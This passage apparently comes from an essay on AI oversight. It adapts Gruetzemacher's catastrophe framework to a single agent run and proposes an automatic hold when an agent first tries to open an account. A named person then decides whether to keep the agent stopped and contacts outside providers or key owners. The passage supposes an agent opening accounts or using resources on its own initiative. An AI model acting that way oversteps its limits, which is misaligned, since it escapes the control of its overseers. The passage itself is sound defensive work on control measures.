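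Gruetzemacher's framework is for catastrophes and leaves out detection, but the distinction also works for a single run. A short automatic hold suits an agent's first attempt to open an account, whatever the agent's motive. After that, a named person needs the authority to keep the agent stopped. That person also needs a way to reach the outside provider or the key's owner, because the company can cancel its own keys but can't switch off someone else's machine.
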